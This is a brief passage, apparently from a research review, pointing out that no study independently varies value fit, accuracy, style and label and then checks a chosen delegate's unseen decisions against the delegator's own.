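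None of these studies varies value fit, accuracy, style and label independently, then compares the chosen delegate's unseen decisions with the delegator's own. It isn't clear that anyone has done this.
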